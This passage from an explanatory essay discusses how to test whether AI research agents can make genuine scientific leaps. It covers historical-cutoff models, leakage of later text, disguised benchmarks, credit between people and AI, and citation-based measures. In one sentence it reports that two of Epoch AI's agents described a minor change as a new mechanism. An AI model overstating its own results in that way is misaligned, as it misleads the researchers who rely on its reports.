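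The study looked at people using AI as a tool, so it is only indirect evidence about research agents. But agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment showed the same tendency, converging on similar ideas unless people gave them different directions. How far automated research narrows a field may therefore depend partly on whether the people in charge devote resources to exploring different directions.

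## What would count as evidence of a genuine leap?

If companies do send research agents in unusual directions, somebody will have to recognise a leap. One way to practise is to test whether a model can make a leap that people have already made, using only earlier knowledge. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Zhang, Demis Hassabis proposed training a language model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein finished in 1915. Another version of the test uses knowledge up to 1901 and looks for special relativity, which dates from 1905.

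The choice of date matters because by 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and, in 1907, the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. A model trained on those papers would start with his main assumptions, and even Zahavy, who thinks language models can't make such jumps, accepts that one could plausibly derive general relativity from there. The 1901 version is a better test of the jump. Huxiu's *Given the world of 1901, could AI invent relativity?* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, predicts that AI would fail it. A model could find that Newton's rule for adding speeds conflicts with the fixed speed of light in Maxwell's equations, and could list dozens of explanations, but it wouldn't identify absolute time as the assumption to give up. Most physicists of the period didn't either, so a model that failed in this way would have done about as well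 as they did.

### Two models from the past

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900, hoping it would come up with quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. According to Zhang, who summarises a report in *Nature*, Hla described to the model phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Hla also gave it the thought experiment about a lift that had helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses. Most of the time it failed, imitating the language of old physics books without working out how the phenomena were related.

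The pulses sound like photons, but Einstein's explanation of 1905 went much further. It gave each packet of light an energy *hf*, where *f* is the light's frequency and *h* is a constant, so the fastest electrons leave the metal with energy

$$K = hf - W$$

where *W* is the energy an electron needs to escape. If violet light delivers 3.1 units per packet and escaping takes 2.3, no electron leaves with more than 0.8, however bright the light is. Brighter light only releases more electrons. "Independent pulses" implies none of this. The phrase might not even be a new idea, since Newton thought that light consisted of particles, and the model had probably read about that theory.

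The other attempt is talkie. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe it as the largest such model they know of. It has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. Those texts include relativity, so a test of the model must use later ideas. Levine and colleagues suggest the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines, and xerography, the photocopying process that Chester Carlson patented in 1942.

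They have reported simpler tests so far. In one, they measured the probability the model assigned to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. It assigned lower probabilities to events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. In another, they gave the model a few example programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and 100 attempts to write each new one. Given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward, it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct programs were either one line long or small changes to the examples. Learning from examples in this way is impressive for a model with no knowledge of computers, but it is far from inventing the computer.

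### Why these tests are hard to trust

The 1930 model sometimes gave correct answers about the 1950s. Levine and colleagues found that it had information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, even though they had filtered out documents containing telltale phrases. Later text can still get through because libraries misdate some books, and later editors add introductions and footnotes to old ones. If only one token in a million came from after 1930, the model would have trained on about 260,000 such tokens, enough for two or three books, one of which could be a popular history of science.

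Later training introduces more modern influences. The team used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. After this training, a smaller version of the model wrote in numbered lists like a modern website. Scanning can also add modern influences, because the most accurate modern scanning software sometimes inserts modern facts into old pages.

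Leaks make a historical model look better than it is, while a shortage of text makes it look worse than a modern model would. *GPT-1905* (2026), a companion to Hla's model with a later cutoff, has 3.29 billion weights and learned from about 40 billion tokens. A common estimate of the computation needed to train a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

which gives about 8 × 10²⁰ operations for GPT-1905 and 2 × 10²² for talkie. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. ChatGPT couldn't prove the Riemann hypothesis either, so a failure by a model of that size would say little about the systems of 2026.

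Much of the old text is also damaged. A model trained on text from ordinary scanning learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on hand-copied versions of the same texts, and simple cleaning raised this to 70 percent. Both projects also rely mainly on English, whereas Planck and Einstein published in German, so the training data may lack many of the papers that a physicist in 1905 would have read first.

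Hints are a less visible problem. In the 1980s, researchers reported that a program called BACON had rediscovered Kepler's laws. Harry Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, objects that it found a pattern in data that already fitted the laws. It's easy to see how much this helped. Here are the distances *D* of three planets from the Sun and the times *P* they take to go round it, both relative to the Earth's:

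| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

When two columns of data rose together, BACON computed their ratio, and when one rose as the other fell, it computed their product. A planet's distance from the Sun (*D*) and its orbital period (*P*) rise together, so BACON computed *D*/*P*. That ratio falls as *D* rises, so it multiplied the two to get *D*²/*P*. This rises as *D*/*P* falls, so it multiplied those and got *D*³/*P*², which is the same for every planet, as Kepler's third law states. BACON was given the quantities and their values, whereas Kepler had to work out which quantities to compare and extract their values from years of observations.

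Hla's lift is an even bigger hint, because Einstein himself used it to approach the problem. Any examiner who knows the answer will find it hard to choose which facts to mention without giving such help. Knowing the answer also affects the marking, since only someone who has heard of photons would see one in the phrase about pulses. An examiner with a list of known discoveries could also dismiss a good idea that isn't on it.

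### Disguised discoveries and invented worlds

Some researchers test modern models on disguised versions of old discoveries instead of relying on weak historical models. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turn landmark discoveries into puzzles that omit the field's terms. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives a good reason for omitting them. In one experiment, a 20-billion-parameter model had to say which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the evidence. Each episode had 12 trials, and guessing would be right half the time.

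| Episode | Real names | Disguised names | Disguised, without statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Einstein or Lorentz | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two constructed cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Overall, the model did well when it could recognise the episode and no better than chance when it couldn't, which suggests that it relied on recall rather than judgement. The separate rows are less consistent. The model always chose Einstein over Lorentz, even in disguise, so either it still recognised the case or this one was easier to judge. Names also helped with the constructed cases, which it presumably hadn't read about, so the words themselves may have contained clues. Five episodes and one fairly small model can't settle this, but a test that leaves the original names in clearly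 isn't measuring discovery.

Shalyt and colleagues propose testing whether AI systems can find simple theories of artificial worlds with hidden laws. Because the worlds are invented, the systems can't rely on remembering the laws. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) takes a similar approach, dividing the path from observations to a theory into four mental steps and testing models on each. This makes it easier to see where a model fails, though a model could pass all four tests and still not use the steps at the right time. A person also has to write the hidden laws, so the solution always lies in a space that someone has already imagined.

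### A model that stops in 2016

For the transformer, the equivalent test would be to train a model on text up to the end of 2016 and ask it to improve machine translation. Nobody seems to have published an attempt, but the test would be worth running because it avoids several of the problems with the relativity test. Text from 2016 is plentiful and already digital, and most of it has a date. The experiments also need little computing, since the base transformer trained in 12 hours on eight GPUs, and a BLEU score doesn't depend on the examiner's hopes.

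The agent's tools would be the main source of leaks. PyTorch, a standard software library for machine learning, now includes a transformer layer, so an agent could find the answer in a list of functions. The agent would need software from 2016, which may not run on current chips. The agent's underlying model would probably also be a transformer, and an agent that could read its own files might copy the design.

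With a cutoff at the end of 2016, the agent would also have access to almost every part of the transformer. An agent that combined them would have done what several human teams were close to doing. That would still be strong evidence, because the transformer is the usual example of what AI supposedly can't invent. A 2014 cutoff would make the test harder.

The examiners should give the transformer paper to a second copy of the agent. If that copy couldn't build a working transformer, the first copy's failure would be better evidence of weak engineering than of weak ideas. They should also accept any other design that beats the transformer's 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, since the aim is to detect any leap, not just a repeat of the transformer.

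In 2025, Wolf suggested a simpler approach, testing a model on a recent discovery that shouldn't be in its training data yet. Epoch AI's test with SDPO works this way. Researchers can use the strongest models, but each discovery is usable only until it enters the training data, and few discoveries in any year are leaps.

### Five criteria for a new discovery

A new discovery has no known answer to compare it with. Five criteria can help judge whether it is a genuine leap, and the transformer shows how well they work and how soon one can apply them.

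| Criterion | The transformer in mid-2017 | The transformer by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| New to the literature | Yes as a whole, though most parts were old | Same |
| Outside the search space that people supplied | Depends on the space | Same |
| Key idea traceable to its source | Yes | Same |
| Adopted by others | Not yet | Yes |
| Opened new problems | Hardly | Yes |

Novelty is the easiest criterion to meet. *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, points out that anyone can get a new and correct result by linking a few known facts. RAND considers it harder to find one that is interesting and important. A strict novelty test would also exclude the transformer, because a 2016 paper had already used attention without recurrence for a different task.

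The search-space criterion is meant to separate finding from inventing. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) raises the underlying question of whether some discoveries require changing the space of possible explanations. But whether an idea lies outside the space depends on how one defines the space. The transformer lies outside a menu of recurrent layers but inside one that includes self-attention. If the space is all computer programs, nothing that runs on a computer lies outside it. A more useful test would be whether people had named the idea's main ingredient in the menu, the prompt or the starting program. AlphaEvolve's matrix method fails this test in part, since its users supplied the equations and asked for near-whole numbers. An agent that removed recurrence when asked only for better translation would pass.

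Adoption is harder to fake, because other researchers have to put time and compute into using an idea. The adopters should have no connection to the developer, since one company's agents may build on each other's ideas only because they share the same tendencies. Wide adoption is also not enough, because thousands of people can switch to faster software without changing the questions they ask.

The last criterion is therefore the most important for a change of framework. The transformer led researchers to ask how to avoid comparing every token with every other, and how to divide compute between larger models and more data. Translation researchers in 2016 had little reason to ask either question. RAND has a similar standard for a conceptual discovery: people who hear it explained should understand it and be able to build further insights on it. A correct theory from an AI system might fail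 that standard. Jeannot worries about theories that predict accurately but that no human can understand, argue about or extend. Other AI systems might be able to extend them, and a leap could then happen in a field that people no longer follow.

### Who gets the credit?

The remaining criterion, that the key idea came from the AI, is easy to apply when the human and AI contributions are easy to separate. Jeannot reports that Donald Knuth, one of the founders of computer science, supplied a combinatorics problem he had spent several weeks on, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved it in a few hours, after about thirty rounds of exploration. In the particle physics case that Anthropic describes, people had found the main result, that a certain quantity isn't zero, and the model contributed a simpler formula for that quantity. The formula was useful for later work, but the paper would have been interesting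 without it.

Most cases are likely to be less clear-cut. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Quo Vadis?* that the human role can shrink to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it, and that it is getting harder to distinguish between a tool, a collaborator and a discoverer. Scientists have no agreed rule for dividing credit between people and AI systems. Many journals refuse to list an AI as an author because an author has to take responsibility for a paper, so their policies don't settle who had the idea.

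The first requirement is a complete log, including the prompts, the failed attempts and the material the system read, since a key idea may have come from any of them. "Attention Is All You Need" did something similar on a small scale by noting who had proposed what.

A log shows who said something first but not whether it was necessary, which the developer can test by rerunning the work with parts missing. This is easier with AI than with people, because a copy of the model saved before the discovery contains no trace of it, while a mathematician who has seen a proof can't forget it. In an invented example, the AI succeeds in 2 percent of attempts on its own, people with a good hint but no AI succeed in 1 percent, and the two together succeed in 40 percent. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, averages what each side adds when it comes first and when it comes second. The AI adds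 2 or 39 percentage points and the people add 1 or 38, so their shares are 20.5 and 19.5.

An equal split is fair here, but it doesn't show that almost all the success depends on having both. Publishing the three success rates is more useful than publishing a single percentage. The rate without the hint matters most for judging whether AI can make leaps. If that rate is close to zero and the hint contained the central analogy, the result is good evidence that people and AI can make a leap together, but weak evidence that AI can make one alone.

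### Can citations measure a leap?

Adoption leaves a trail of citations, and researchers have tried to turn it into a number. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed the best-known one, the disruption index, in 2017. It rests on the idea that a paper that replaces earlier work makes later authors stop citing that work:

$$D = \frac{a - b}{a + b + c}$$

Here *a* is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only the references. The index is 1 if all of these later papers are counted in *a*, and −1 if all are counted in *b*.

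The index suits the transformer in principle. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) finds that most of the papers cited in "Attention Is All You Need" cite two foundational papers, the 1997 paper on the LSTM and the 2014 paper that introduced attention. Someone who builds on the transformer today has little reason to cite the LSTM.

The transformer paper also cites work that stayed popular for other reasons, which lowers its *D*. Suppose that 60,000 later papers cite it alone (*a*), 40,000 cite it along with at least one of its references (*b*), and 300,000 cite only its references (*c*). Then *D* is 20,000/400,000, or 0.05. Now suppose that the paper had not cited the work on residual connections, which are widely used in image recognition. If *c* fell to 100,000 and 15,000 papers moved from *b* to *a*, *D* would rise to 50,000/200,000, or 0.25, which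 is five times as high for the same invention.

Citation habits also distort the index. The 2025 study notes that authors often cite software, methods and algorithms only because they used them, and leave out their predecessors, regardless of the size of the intellectual advance. A useful software library can therefore score as high as a revolutionary discovery. The index is also unreliable for new papers, because when a paper has only ten citations, the habits of a couple of citing authors can change its sign. It is probably best for comparing large groups of old papers, and a poor way to judge whether one AI result from 2026 is a leap.

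### Why recognition takes years

Waiting for more citations helps, but an invention often needs other developments before its value is visible. Carlson's xerography patent dates from 1942, and the first really successful office copier went on sale in 1959. Turing's paper answered a question in logic years before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. Most of the transformer's advantage appeared only in much larger models.

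This delay could soon matter more. Agents may shorten the time it takes to try an idea, but they can also produce far more ideas that look promising in the first week. The important ones may look just like the rest until other groups have tried to build on them.

### How many failures would show that AI can't do it?

Leaps are rare among people too, so a small number of failures by AI means little. Suppose that one human research project in 50,000 yields a leap and that agents are exactly as good. The chance that 1,000 agent projects produce none is

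$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000} \approx e^{-0.02} \approx 0.98$$

Someone who was undecided between "agents match people" and "agents never make leaps" should move from 50 percent belief in the first view to 49.5 percent. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that agents fall below the human rate, one would need *n* projects without a leap, where

$$e^{-n/50{,}000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = 50{,}000 \ln 20 \approx 150{,}000$$

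At the $3,000 that Kirgis and colleagues allowed each agent for model use, that would cost about $450 million.

Even this number is optimistic. If judges recognise only half of all leaps at the time, it doubles to 300,000. If agents come up with the same ideas so often that ten projects are worth only one, it rises tenfold. The 2026 contests had at most a few hundred runs each. They are good evidence about how agents work, but we wouldn't expect human researchers to make a leap in so few runs either.

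A single success would be much more informative, if it was real. Suppose judges wrongly announce a leap in one project in 10,000. There would then be five false leaps for every true one, so an announcement would have only a one in six chance of being right. Agents that describe a minor change as a new mechanism, as both of Epoch AI's did, would lower that chance.

The historical tests are valuable for the same reason, despite their flaws. They use problems with solutions known to be within reach, so a capable system should succeed far more often than once in 50,000 attempts. If a capable system should rediscover the transformer in one run out of 20, then 59 independent runs that all fail are enough for 95 percent confidence that the tested system falls short, and a laboratory could afford that many runs.

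### What should change people's minds?

Sceptics should take notice if an agent with a 2016 knowledge cutoff, asked only to improve translation and given tools that reveal no later work, dropped recurrence and got the resulting model to work. Success in several runs would be more convincing, because a single success might come from a leak. Among new discoveries, the best evidence would be an idea that can be traced to the AI in the logs, that unconnected groups adopt, and that leads them to problems they weren't working on before. The Riemann proof and the unit distance result already count against the view that AI can only repeat what it has read, but both are too recent to have led other groups to new problems.

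More records in speed contests shouldn't do much to persuade a sceptic, since known techniques can produce them. An optimist can also reasonably ignore a failure by a model with three billion weights trained on badly scanned newspapers.

An optimist should lower their expectations if the strongest models could build the transformer from the paper but never came up with it in dozens of clean runs. The same is true if AI's biggest results kept disappearing when rerun without a person's hint, or if agents did most of the research for years and other groups took up none of their ideas. The results could also be mixed. Shalyt and colleagues point out that AI might find the laws of artificial worlds, or rediscover old theories, and still produce nothing comparable in real physics. The remaining theories might then be too complicated or too hard to test, which would hold back human physicists too.

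Experts may go on disagreeing even with good evidence. In June 2025, RAND predicted a "messy middle ground" in which some experts call an AI's ideas groundbreaking, others call them obvious, and outsiders can't tell who is right. It expected this because researchers judge importance partly by beauty and fashion, and because they pass ideas back and forth with a model so often that nobody can later say whose they were. RAND correctly expected mathematics to be the easiest place for AI to succeed, because a computer can check a proof. Such a check settled whether the Riemann proof is correct, but there is still disagreement about how new its ideas are, as RAND's reasoning would suggest.

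People can narrow such disputes by saying beforehand what evidence they would accept. Tao, for example, predicted that proving the Riemann hypothesis would require new mathematics or a new connection. Number theorists can now check whether the proof contains either, which is more definite than deciding whether it feels like a leap.
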